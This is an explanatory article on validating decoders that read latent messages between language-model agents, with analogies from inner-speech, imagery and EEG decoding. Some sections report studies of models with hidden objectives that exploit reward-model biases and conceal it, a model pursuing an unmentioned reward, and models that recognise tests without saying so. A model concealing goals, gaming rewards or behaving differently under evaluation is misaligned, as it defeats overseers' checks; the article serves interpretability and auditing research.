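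Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 also scored above 99% with the true message, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 84% to 86%. When the registry was a short paragraph instead of a list, Qwen3-8B again scored 100% with the true message and less than 7% in every control condition. Those control scores are far below chance and need careful interpretation, because Cheng and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. With irrelevant or zeroed messages, only about a fifth to a quarter of the outputs contained an answer in the required format.

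In another test, the receiver also had the registry in its own prompt. It scored 100% whether the message was right, wrong or irrelevant. Because the scores were perfect, the test couldn't detect a small benefit from the message, but it indicates that the same receiver can depend completely on a message in one situation and have no measurable need for it in another.

Cheng and colleagues then ran the swaps on ordinary benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. These are the average accuracies for Qwen3-8B over five runs of 500 questions.

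| Benchmark | True message | Other-example message | Zeros | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Replacing the message with random numbers brought accuracy close to zero on all three, so the replacements were certainly reaching the receiver. But accuracy hardly changed when the message was about a different question.

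On MedQA, a tester could easily misread the other controls. Substituting a message about a different patient lowered the score by only 0.4 points, but zeroing the message lowered it by 14.7, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the receiver uses the content. The no-message runs help to explain the rest of the drop. About 3.7 points came from damage done by the zeros themselves, and about 10.6 came from losing the benefit of having a real message of any kind. Some of that benefit was in formatting, because the scoring software couldn't read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers without a message, compared with 34 with the true one.

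A message can also do harm. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B answered 95.6% of questions correctly alone and 88.3% with the true message.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A statistically insignificant difference after swapping the messages doesn't show that the receiver ignores them. Suppose the courier finds 15 of 20 parcels with the true messages and 13 of 20 with messages from other examples. The 10-point difference isn't significant, but if the two sets of deliveries are independent, its 90% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +34 points. The sample is too small to tell whether the messages do nothing or help a great deal.

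An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect worth caring about. Let d be the accuracy with true messages minus the accuracy with other-example messages. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, which have to reject both of these possibilities:

d ≤ −δ and d ≥ +δ

If each test uses a 5% threshold, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for d to lie between −δ and +δ. Failing the test means only that the data haven't ruled out an effect, not that there is one.

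Cheng and colleagues set the margin δ at 2.8 points before seeing the results. For Qwen3-8B, the interval ran from −0.98 to +0.98 on GSM8K and from −1.34 to +2.14 on MedQA, both within the margin. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed. One of them, the 4B model on GSM8K, also had a statistically significant gain of 1.52 points from the right message, so an effect can be real and still smaller than the margin.

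Mistral-Nemo-12B did not pass the equivalence test. Its interval on GSM8K, −2.55 to +0.31, was inside the margin, but the result did not hold after correction for testing more than one benchmark. Cheng and colleagues therefore report that they detected no advantage and did not establish equivalence. Zhang and Emu used a stricter margin of 1 point, and none of their plotted intervals for CAG and SSG on GSM8K and MATH-500 fit inside it. The small or uncertain effects they found for the 8B model are therefore not evidence that the right message makes no difference.

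The 2.8-point margin is open to dispute. It is the average improvement that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS over agents that exchange text, not a difference between right and wrong messages. They also reported smaller improvements, from −1.6 to +2.3 points, for the individual models and benchmarks in the seven tests. All seven intervals would still fit within a margin of 2.3 points, but only two would fit within 1 point and none within half a point. The audit can therefore rule out moderate effects but not slight ones.

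The intervals also cover only the randomness in the receiver's sampling, because all five runs used the same questions and the same swaps. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the GSM8K test for Qwen3-8B on 500 other questions. The right message again had no visible benefit (a difference of −0.64 points).

In both audits, the true message helps Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but Zhang and Emu's estimate of 5.17 points is more than three times as large as Cheng and colleagues'. The smaller estimate probably deserves more weight because it comes from 2,500 answers with the true message, compared with 300 for Zhang and Emu. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

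For a decoder, the margin should depend on what the readings are meant to explain. A company investigating the loss of one parcel in a hundred can't treat a 2-point effect as negligible.

### The same test gives different results for different systems

Even when a receiver needs information, the channel may not deliver it. Cheng and colleagues also gave the registry task to two other systems that pass key-value caches. The first, KVComm (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), sends the cache from only some of the sender's layers, as few as 30%. It picks layers that receive a lot of attention and favours those around a certain depth. The second, C2C, uses a trained network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can take in.

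The table gives average scores over three runs of 500 cases, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver throughout.

| System | True message | Other-example message | Irrelevant registry | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

KVComm delivered some of the information. In every run, the receiver scored 7 to 11 points higher with the true message than with a message from another example. With C2C, the receiver scored 17 points higher with the true message than with zeros, but no higher than with a message about the wrong registry. A tester who had compared the true message only with zeros would have concluded that C2C communicated the registry. In all three systems, the receiver scored nearly 100% when the registry was in its prompt as text, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the low scores.

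These figures don't show which of the three designs is best in general. In tests by Shi and colleagues, where the sender had a document and the receiver had only a question about it, KVComm did about as well as a single model given both. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt KVComm's code to Qwen3-8B, though they also chose the layers using examples of the registry task, which should have helped. The main published tests of C2C use a much smaller receiver. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the registry with C2C, but three runs without an equivalence test don't show that there was none.

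### Test the decoder where the message matters

A decoder validation should therefore start with a task in which the sender has information that the receiver needs. The tester first checks that the receiver does clearly better with the true messages than with messages swapped in from other examples, and only then scores the decoder's readings of those same true messages. The tester can later reuse the swapped messages to check whether the decoder's output depends on its input. The locker company already has such a task, but it needs to start logging each message together with the locker the courier opens.

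The company then has to repeat the swap under the conditions where it plans to use the decoder. If couriers start seeing the record themselves, the messages may stop affecting them even though the decoder scores as well as before.

When an adequate equivalence test finds that the right message makes no meaningful difference, readings from that channel can support at most claims of recovery or faithfulness. They may still be useful. If the dispatcher's messages contained a plan to hide parcels, the company would want to know even if no courier ever acted on it. But the company could use the readings only as evidence about the dispatcher, not to explain what the courier did.

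The conclusion also applies only to the behaviour the tester measured. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, and a message that leaves accuracy unchanged could still affect how the receiver words its answer or which tools it uses.

A positive result is also limited, because it concerns the whole message and the decoder may read only part of it. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of LatentMAS that discards the cached prompts and passes on only the latest latent steps. On the registry task, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver got the true message or one from another example. Most outputs no longer contained a readable answer, so the test doesn't settle where the information was. The result is consistent with the receiver having taken the registry from the sender's cached prompt. In that case, a decoder applied to the latent steps would be reading a part of the message that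 the receiver didn't need.

Even when the decoder takes in the whole message, the swap doesn't show which parts of it the receiver uses. The courier might act on the locker number and ignore whether the parcel is fragile, though the decoder's reading would include both. To find out whether the courier uses a particular fact, the tester has to change only that fact in the message.

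## Obtain messages whose content is known

To judge whether a decoder's reading is correct, a tester has to know what the message contains from a source other than the decoder. Testers can't learn this by inspecting the vectors, so they control something that shapes the message, such as the sender's prompt or training data, and infer what the message should contain. This inference can go wrong in different ways depending on the method.

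### Plant a random fact in the sender's prompt

As in the registry task, software can make up a fact for each case, write it into the sender's prompt and keep a copy as the answer key. New cases take almost no effort to generate, and because the facts are made up, the decoder can't have learned the answers in advance.

However, the key records what the sender saw, and the sender may have left the fact out of its message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they scored their autoencoders on five tasks where they could predict what an activation would contain. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% over training. One possible reason they give is that the chosen activation lacked the information, in which case no decoder could have done much better. With messages between agents, the swap test can show that the fact was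 in the message if the receiver needs the true message to answer correctly.

A high score can also mislead, because the decoder may only be recovering the text of the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test that gives the model identical tokens after different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The locker company could do the same by ending every record with "Please collect the parcel" and decoding only the vectors from that sentence. Because the sentence never changes, a decoder that names the right locker must be using information the dispatcher carried forward from the record.

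### Train a secret into the sender

Auditors also want to find knowledge that appears in no prompt. To test whether a decoder can do this, researchers can train a secret into the sender's weights. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the secret-word test of Karvonen and colleagues, with 20 copies of a model, each trained to keep a different word secret. A prompt such as "Hint me" brings the word into the model's activations, and the oracle then has to answer "What is the secret word in this text?" The tester chose each word, so they can check the oracle's answer against it.

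*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that an activation oracle scored an average of 0.79 on secret words of this kind. An agent that looks up similar activations in a stored collection scored 0.73. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a learned set of features, scored 0.51 even with a language model guessing the word from those features.

Here too, a low score has more than one possible explanation, because a secret stored in the weights may not appear in the activations the decoder receives. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses probes and the logit lens to check separately whether the secret word can be recovered from the activations. It also records the probability and rank the oracle gives the right word, because an oracle can rank that word highly and still output another.

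The result can depend on which layer the decoder reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced readings about reward-model bias, some of which named the Oxford study. Autoencoders trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the same model produced readings that mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

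A trained-in secret also stays the same in every message, so 20 secret words give only 20 independent cases, however many prompts the tester uses. A decoder built from a copy of the sender may even have the secret in its own weights, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. This method suits questions about what a sender has learned in general, but it is a poor substitute for random facts when the company wants to know what a particular message contains.

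### Run the sender with and without one input

A tester who can't list everything in a message can still control how two messages differ. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code rewarding even numbers to the system prompt, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The added line must have caused the change, so the decoder had something to find. Its readings stated that even numbers earned a reward.

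The comparison shows that the line influenced the model, but not how the model interpreted it. Claude might have been pursuing the reward, or the code might just have made even numbers more likely. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Replacing an input is usually better than deleting it, because deletion changes the prompt's length and format as well as its content. If two records differ only in whether they name locker 2 or locker 3, the decoder's readings should differ only in the locker.

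### Cue the content: inner speech

Neuroscientists who decode inner speech ask a person to imagine words that the experimenter has chosen, because they can't read a prompt or a set of weights to find out which words the person has in mind. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, did this with four people who had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in each person's motor cortex.

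Four participants imagined saying single words from a set of seven. Three of them then imagined saying whole sentences that appeared on a screen. A decoder turned their brain activity into likely speech sounds, and a language model turned those sounds into words. Kunz and colleagues measured the word error rate, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the cued sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates for the three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%.

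Two participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. The figure of "up to 74% accuracy" comes from the 26% error rate. The test was small, with 15, 25 and 29 sentences in its three sessions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 26% error rate is 15.5% to 32.3%.

Cueing a participant to imagine a sentence supplies ground truth because the experimenter knows the sentence before the decoder produces any output. The cue is still only indirect evidence of what the participant imagined, since nobody can check that they imagined exactly those words. If the output matches the cue far more often than chance, that is good evidence that the participant followed the instruction and that the decoder works. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have failed or the participant's attention may have wandered.

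Even a match can have another explanation. In the large-vocabulary test shown in the paper, the sentence stayed on the screen during decoding. Kunz and colleagues found that silent reading produces similar patterns in the same areas, so some of the decoded signal may have come from reading the sentence.

### Inner speech without a cue

Kunz and colleagues wanted to know whether they could decode inner speech that nobody had asked for, so they designed tasks that people tend to solve by talking to themselves. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The instructions didn't say how to remember them. Classifiers distinguished pairs of sequences that differed in one position with better than chance accuracy for all three positions.

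The joystick movements could have explained this, so the study included two control tasks. The direction was not decodable with a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, or when the participant memorised a drawing made of three lines. In a further test with arrows, decoding improved when the participant remembered them in words rather than as a picture. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only for the first arrow.

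In the counting task, two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind. The experimenters couldn't know which number a person was on at any moment, but they knew the numbers should go up. They restricted the decoder to number words and had it predict each one independently, so it couldn't produce a rising sequence just because numbers often come in order. The decoded numbers rose by an average of 0.48 per position for one participant and 0.33 for the other, compared with 1 for a perfect transcript of someone counting one by one. Ordinary cued sentences, decoded in the same way, showed no rise.

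The result was much weaker when the decoder could choose from its full vocabulary. It then produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other. These averages were higher than for ordinary sentences, but low given that the participants were counting at least ten objects.

Kunz and colleagues also gave open prompts, such as asking participants to think of a favourite film quotation. They describe most of the decoded sentences as "largely gibberish" and chose not to publish them, partly because they couldn't tell whether the text matched what the participants had thought.

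| Prompt | Participant T15 | Participant T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Think of something verbal, such as a quotation | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Think of something from your own life | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| "Clear your mind" | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The decoder produced about five words even when participants were trying to think of nothing. The experiment can't show whether these words were spurious or came from stray inner speech, because people are bad at thinking of nothing.

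Success on cued sentences is therefore weak evidence about spontaneous thought. A cued sentence is complete and grammatical, and the participant rehearses it deliberately, in a style of inner speech chosen for consistency. Spontaneous thought may come in fragments or pictures, or not in words at all. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could read cued inner speech better than chance, which is some evidence of transfer. But the arrow and counting tests recovered only directions and numbers, in tasks designed to elicit them. A company that tests its decoder on messages it scripted should expect a similar gap when the agents send their own.

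### Train on seen pictures, test on imagined ones

Research on mental imagery has measured a gap of this kind. *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which eight people learned to associate 18 letters with six simple shapes, six detailed pictures and six concepts, such as "banana". In the scanner they saw only a letter and had to imagine what it stood for. The letter looks nothing like the picture, so a decoder can't succeed by detecting what the person saw.

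Kneeland and colleagues took decoders trained on scans of people looking at photographs and applied them to the new scans. They showed 500 human raters the original picture with two reconstructions, one of which came from a different picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *MIRAGE* later presented a decoder designed to generalize to imagery, and *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of the field by Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), reported its results alongside the others.

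| Decoder | Detailed pictures, seen | Detailed pictures, imagined | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 90.6% | 64.8% | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| MindEye1 | 89.3% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 71.0% |
| Brain Diffuser | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| MIRAGE | 87.7% | 83.2% | 80.8% | 73.9% |
| iCNN | 73.2% | 70.0% | 75.9% | 66.8% |

MindEye2 was the best of these decoders on detailed pictures that people saw and the worst on the same pictures when people imagined them. It did no better than guessing on imagined shapes. Kneeland and colleagues suspect that its complex architecture is the cause, because the performance of Brain Diffuser, which relies on simple linear regression, fell much less. Someone who chose a decoder for imagined pictures by its scores on seen pictures could therefore choose the wrong one. The same risk applies when people use activation oracles and natural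 language autoencoders on latent messages.

The imagined pictures also have an imperfect answer key. Let r be the reconstruction, c the picture the letter stands for, and s the picture the person really imagined. If d measures distance between pictures, then

|d(r, c) − d(r, s)| ≤ d(c, s)

The score against the key can therefore be wrong by as much as the distance between the cued picture and the imagined one, which nobody can measure. Zhang and colleagues call this distance the proxy gap. They add that this limit on the error doesn't hold in general for similarity scores such as human ratings. Running more trials doesn't remove the error. If someone always imagines the scene with fewer details than the original, every score shifts in the same direction.

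In the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, every reconstruction that researchers scored against an image was of a picture the person had seen before, not one they had made up from a description. Planted facts leave the same gap in tests of agents. A decoder that can find a locker number the dispatcher copied from a record may still fail on a plan the dispatcher worked out itself, which an auditor would most want to read.

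### Shift a state that nobody can observe

Some of the states that auditors care about have no known correct answer to check a decoder against. For example, language models can often tell that they are in a safety test and may behave differently as a result, which makes the test less informative. Anyone can see a model's suspicion if the model writes it down, but otherwise there is no record to compare the decoder's output with.

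Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being evaluated doesn't settle what it believed at the time, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion. A model can also identify evaluations more often than its predecessor when asked, but mention them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

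Researchers can try to strengthen or weaken a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then check whether the decoder's output changes in the same direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder as the decoder. They decoded the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, had another model judge whether each reading referred to a test, and flagged the transcript if at least one did. The judge agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 readings.

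Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first compared evaluations with real use. The decoder flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

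The researchers next steered the model. They recorded its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched prompt without that statement. While the model worked, they added or subtracted the difference in activations at every layer. On all six evaluations in this test, adding the difference raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

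Each manipulation has its own weakness. Evaluations also differ from real use in subject matter, and the two flagged coding transcripts show that subject matter alone can trigger the measure. Steering adds test-related content directly to the activations the decoder reads, so the readings might change even if the model's belief does not. Making a prompt more realistic may change something other than the cues that reveal a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in agentic scenarios, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

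Agreement among the three is stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because a rival explanation has to fit them all. At least one does, namely that the decoder might be responding to how much a text resembles a test, whether or not the model has concluded that it is one. The evidence supports using the measure to compare groups of transcripts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but not to judge a single transcript.

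The percentages also mean little in absolute terms. With 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the noise floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% may be noise, though 26% is clearly higher. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers decode. If each reading had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, decoding 50 tokens would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts, and decoding 200 about 18%. On a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail, the decoder flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did.

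Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label for each transcript. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training stopped the model from discussing the symbol or its suspicions in its reasoning. The decoders they tested were ten linear probes, 22 measures from a method related to the logit lens, and activation oracles, and none could reliably predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared.

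They didn't test natural language autoencoders, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it does show that detecting awareness in a single case is hard even when the clues are conspicuous. The label is also imperfect. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in only 0.4% of answers on a set of agentic tasks. In those tasks, the model either didn't believe the statement or believed it and left out the symbol.

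Injecting known content gives the tester a more exact answer key. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model could report it. The same procedure can test a decoder, because the tester knows which concept was added. But the added vector may be stronger or cleaner than anything the model would produce itself.

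### Include messages with no locker in them

The locker company can observe everything the dispatcher receives, so it can build a better test than the neuroscientists could. Every message should have the usual 16 vectors, so that the decoder cannot infer anything about the content from the message's length.

| What the dispatcher receives | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| A record with a randomly chosen locker | That locker |
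| The same record with only the locker changed | The new locker, with the rest unchanged |
| The parcel's size and the rules for assigning lockers | The locker that the rules give |
| A record of a fragile parcel and a waiting customer, with no locker | The parcel and the customer, but no locker |
| A note about the van's tyres | The tyres, but no parcel or locker |

The row with the assignment rules tests content that the dispatcher has to work out. The last two rows contain the "empty" messages, which have content but nothing about lockers. The vendor's 400 messages included no empty ones, so always naming a locker did not lower a decoder's score.

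Suppose the company tries 100 empty messages and the decoder names a locker in 90 of them. (All these figures are illustrative.) Suppose also that half of the messages in daily use contain no locker. Out of 100 messages in daily use, the decoder names the right locker for 41 of the 50 that contain one and the wrong locker for the other 9. It also names a locker for 45 of the 50 that contain none. In total, it names a locker 95 times and is right 41 times, or 43%. The vendor's 82% was accurate for messages that contained a locker, but the company can't know in advance which messages those are.

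Before concluding that the decoder made up a locker, the company should check whether the dispatcher did so when the record lacked one. It can pass the messages from those records to the courier. If the courier tends to open the locker that the decoder reads in each message, the dispatcher probably put it there. If the courier's choices are unrelated to the decoder's readings, the decoder more likely made up the lockers, provided that the courier follows messages that do name one.

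The number of empty messages matters too. If the decoder invents no lockers in 20 of them, its true invention rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it invents none in 100, the upper limit is about 3%.

A decoder that fails this test may be fixable. To make a decoder for attempted speech ignore inner speech, Kunz and colleagues added inner speech to its training data with the label "silence". In offline tests, the decoder then output nothing during inner speech and lost little accuracy on attempted speech. The locker vendor could also train its decoder on empty messages labelled "silence". The company should then test the decoder on a kind of empty message that was left out of training, because the decoder may have learned only to output nothing about tyres.

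## Keep the test data separate from the training data

The vendor's 82% is a fair measure of the decoder only if the vendor kept the test messages separate from the training messages. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the decoder during training or influences its developers' choices. It can give a high score to a decoder that would do badly on new messages.

### How cross-validation works

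Suppose the vendor had only 400 labelled messages in total. Setting many of them aside for testing would leave too few for training. Cross-validation gets round this by using every message for both purposes at different times. In the five-fold version, the vendor shuffles the messages and deals them into five groups, or folds, of 80. It trains a decoder on four folds and tests it on the fifth, then starts again with a fresh decoder and a different test fold, until each fold has served once as the test. The score is the average accuracy:

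A = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) / 5

If the five decoders get 68, 64, 66, 63 and 67 messages right, the total is 328 out of 400, or 82%. (These figures, like all those for the locker company, are illustrative.)

The vendor tests each decoder only on messages outside its training folds. But the average score across folds predicts the decoder's performance on future messages only if those messages differ from the training messages as much as the test messages did. After a random shuffle, the test messages may hardly differ from the training messages.

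### How test data leaks into training

If the dispatcher's records follow ten templates, such as "Parcel 4471 is in locker 3", and there are four lockers, each of the 40 combinations of template and locker accounts for ten of the 400 messages. Those ten are near-duplicates that differ only in the parcel number. When the vendor shuffles individual messages into folds, the chance that none of a test message's nine near-duplicates ends up in the training data is less than one in a million. A decoder could therefore score well by finding the most similar training message and repeating its label.

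Messages from the same conversation share a customer, a date and much of their earlier context, so the training and test data aren't fully separate if both contain messages from one conversation. The problem is worse for tools that read one activation at a time, because a single text yields hundreds of activations and neighbouring ones are similar. If the developer shuffles activations instead of texts before splitting the data, nearly every text will have activations in both sets.

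Developers have to choose a layer, a prompt and a moment to stop training, and keeping the combination that scores best on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose a decoder knows nothing and guesses among the four lockers. If the vendor tries 50 combinations on the same 100 messages and the results are independent, the best will score about 35%, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one will beat guessing at the 5% significance level. Developers can avoid this by making these choices with a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds and using the test fold only once.

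Developers often normalise each message by subtracting the average vector and dividing by the spread. If they calculate the average and spread from all 400 messages, the test messages affect how the decoder processes its training data. The effect is usually small, but it is larger when the dataset is small or when the preparation uses the labels, for example by keeping only the dimensions that differ most between lockers. The developer should calculate these quantities from the training folds only and apply them unchanged to the test fold.

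### Selecting data with the answers in view

Circular analysis, or double dipping, is neuroscientists' term for using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 functional brain-imaging (fMRI) papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge.

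To show how much damage mixing test and training data can do, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the participants judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to pick out the points in one brain region that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier could tell both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

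They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. By chance, some points had varied with the conditions in the same way in both halves of the data, and the selection step had picked those points. When they selected points without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect for object type and produced a false one for task, and its results alone could not show which effect was real.

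Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may be small. But distortion can persist even when the selection uses strict statistics and correctly finds an active region. In 100 simulations, they selected a region by comparing condition A with condition D, then compared A with B, which had no true difference. The second comparison was significant at the 5% level 20 times, instead of the expected five.

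A developer who picks the best layer on all 400 messages and cross-validates afterwards makes the same mistake, however carefully they do the cross-validation.

### Classifiers that learned the time

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could use EEG to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people each saw 50 pictures of every kind, for half a second each. All 50 pictures of one kind came in a single block, with a ten-second blank screen between blocks, and the researchers split each block's recordings between the training and test data.

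EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. The network could have learned to recognise the block instead of the object. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested this in several ways. An earlier version of their paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), gives these figures for the original type of network:

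| Data and split | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings, original split | 93.7% |
| Original recordings, one millisecond of signal per picture | 92.9% |
| Original recordings, one whole person held out | 2.7% |
| New recordings, pictures in random order | 2.9% |

The second row is suspicious because a response to a picture unfolds over time, so one randomly chosen millisecond should carry much less information than the full recording. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because holding out a person separates the blocks but also requires the network to work on an unfamiliar brain. Li and colleagues therefore recorded one person several times. Classifiers trained on one session and tested on another did no better than chance when the blocks came in a different order.

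They also took recordings in which the pictures appeared in random order and gave every picture in a block the same arbitrary label. The labels were unrelated to the pictures, yet accuracy was nearly perfect when slow drift was not filtered out.

The original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accept that slow drift had inflated the 83% accuracy, but report about 50% after filtering it out. They argue that Li and colleagues tired their participants with sessions of over 23 minutes, which weakened the brain's response to the pictures and left mostly drift. They also tried to classify the blank periods between blocks. If the classifier relied on drift, it should have assigned each blank period to the class of a neighbouring block, but it did so only slightly more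 often than chance.

The 50% is not enough to support the claim, because Palazzo and colleagues obtained it with the original split, in which training and test recordings shared blocks. Filtering also doesn't remove everything that identifies a block. On filtered recordings, the best classifier in Li and colleagues' earlier version scored 60.5% when the pictures came in blocks and 2.1% when they came in random order. The result for the blank periods is harder to dismiss, though a classifier trained on people looking at pictures may fail on blank screens for reasons unrelated to drift.

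In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) answered much of the objection about tiredness. They showed one person 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions, with regular breaks, and saw a clear response to the pictures in every run. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0%, which is reliably above the 2.5% expected by chance, so the signal contains some information about the object, but far less than the original figure implied. They also write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", meaning that it carries information about when it was recorded.

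*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports EEG recordings from ten watermelons, which have no brain activity to decode. The researchers recorded each watermelon for more than an hour and divided the recordings into 40 blocks, labelled as if the watermelons had been looking at 40 kinds of picture. A simple network predicted the labels with 88.8% accuracy. In a second test, modelled on a study of emotions, several blocks shared each label. Accuracy was 88.7% when the researchers split individual samples at random between training and test data, but fell to chance when they held out whole blocks for testing.

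Xu and colleagues could not make that correction for the picture arrangement. It has only one block for each kind of picture, so holding out a block removes every example of its label from training, and no other split can fix this. The locker company would have the same problem if all its messages about locker 1 came from Monday and all those about locker 2 came from Tuesday. To avoid this, it has to mix the lockers within each day and each conversation when it collects the messages.

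### Leaked sentences in brain-to-text decoding

Decoders that write sentences can also memorise sentences from their training data. Researchers who train such decoders on brain recordings often use datasets in which many people hear or read the same texts. If they hold out some of the people for testing, the recordings come from unfamiliar brains, but the correct sentences were already in the training data.

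Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, examined the five ways researchers had been splitting such data across people. Each one let the test participants' recordings or the test sentences into training, and most let in both. They then built a split that kept both out and used it to re-evaluate two leading decoders, UniCoRN and EEG2Text. They also fed the decoders shuffled brain signals to see how much the scores depended on the brain. The scores below are BLEU-1, which runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of the decoder's words that also occur in the correct text.

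| Decoder and data | Split | True signals | Shuffled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniCoRN, fMRI | By person | 49.56 | 47.39 |
| UniCoRN, fMRI | By story | 26.37 | 20.18 |
| UniCoRN, fMRI | Clean | 22.83 | 18.21 |
| EEG2Text, EEG | By person | 51.22 | 50.63 |
| EEG2Text, EEG | Clean | 24.49 | 18.72 |

The clean split cut both decoders' scores by more than half. With the split by person, shuffling the brain signals made almost no difference, so nearly all of the score came from memorised text. With the clean split, the signals made a difference of about five points for UniCoRN and six for EEG2Text.

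Leakage can also lead developers to pick a worse decoder. The version of UniCoRN trained on the split by person originally scored more than twice as high as the version trained on the clean split. When Yin and colleagues tested both on a further test set that shared nothing with the training data, the first version scored 18.43 and the second scored 21.64.

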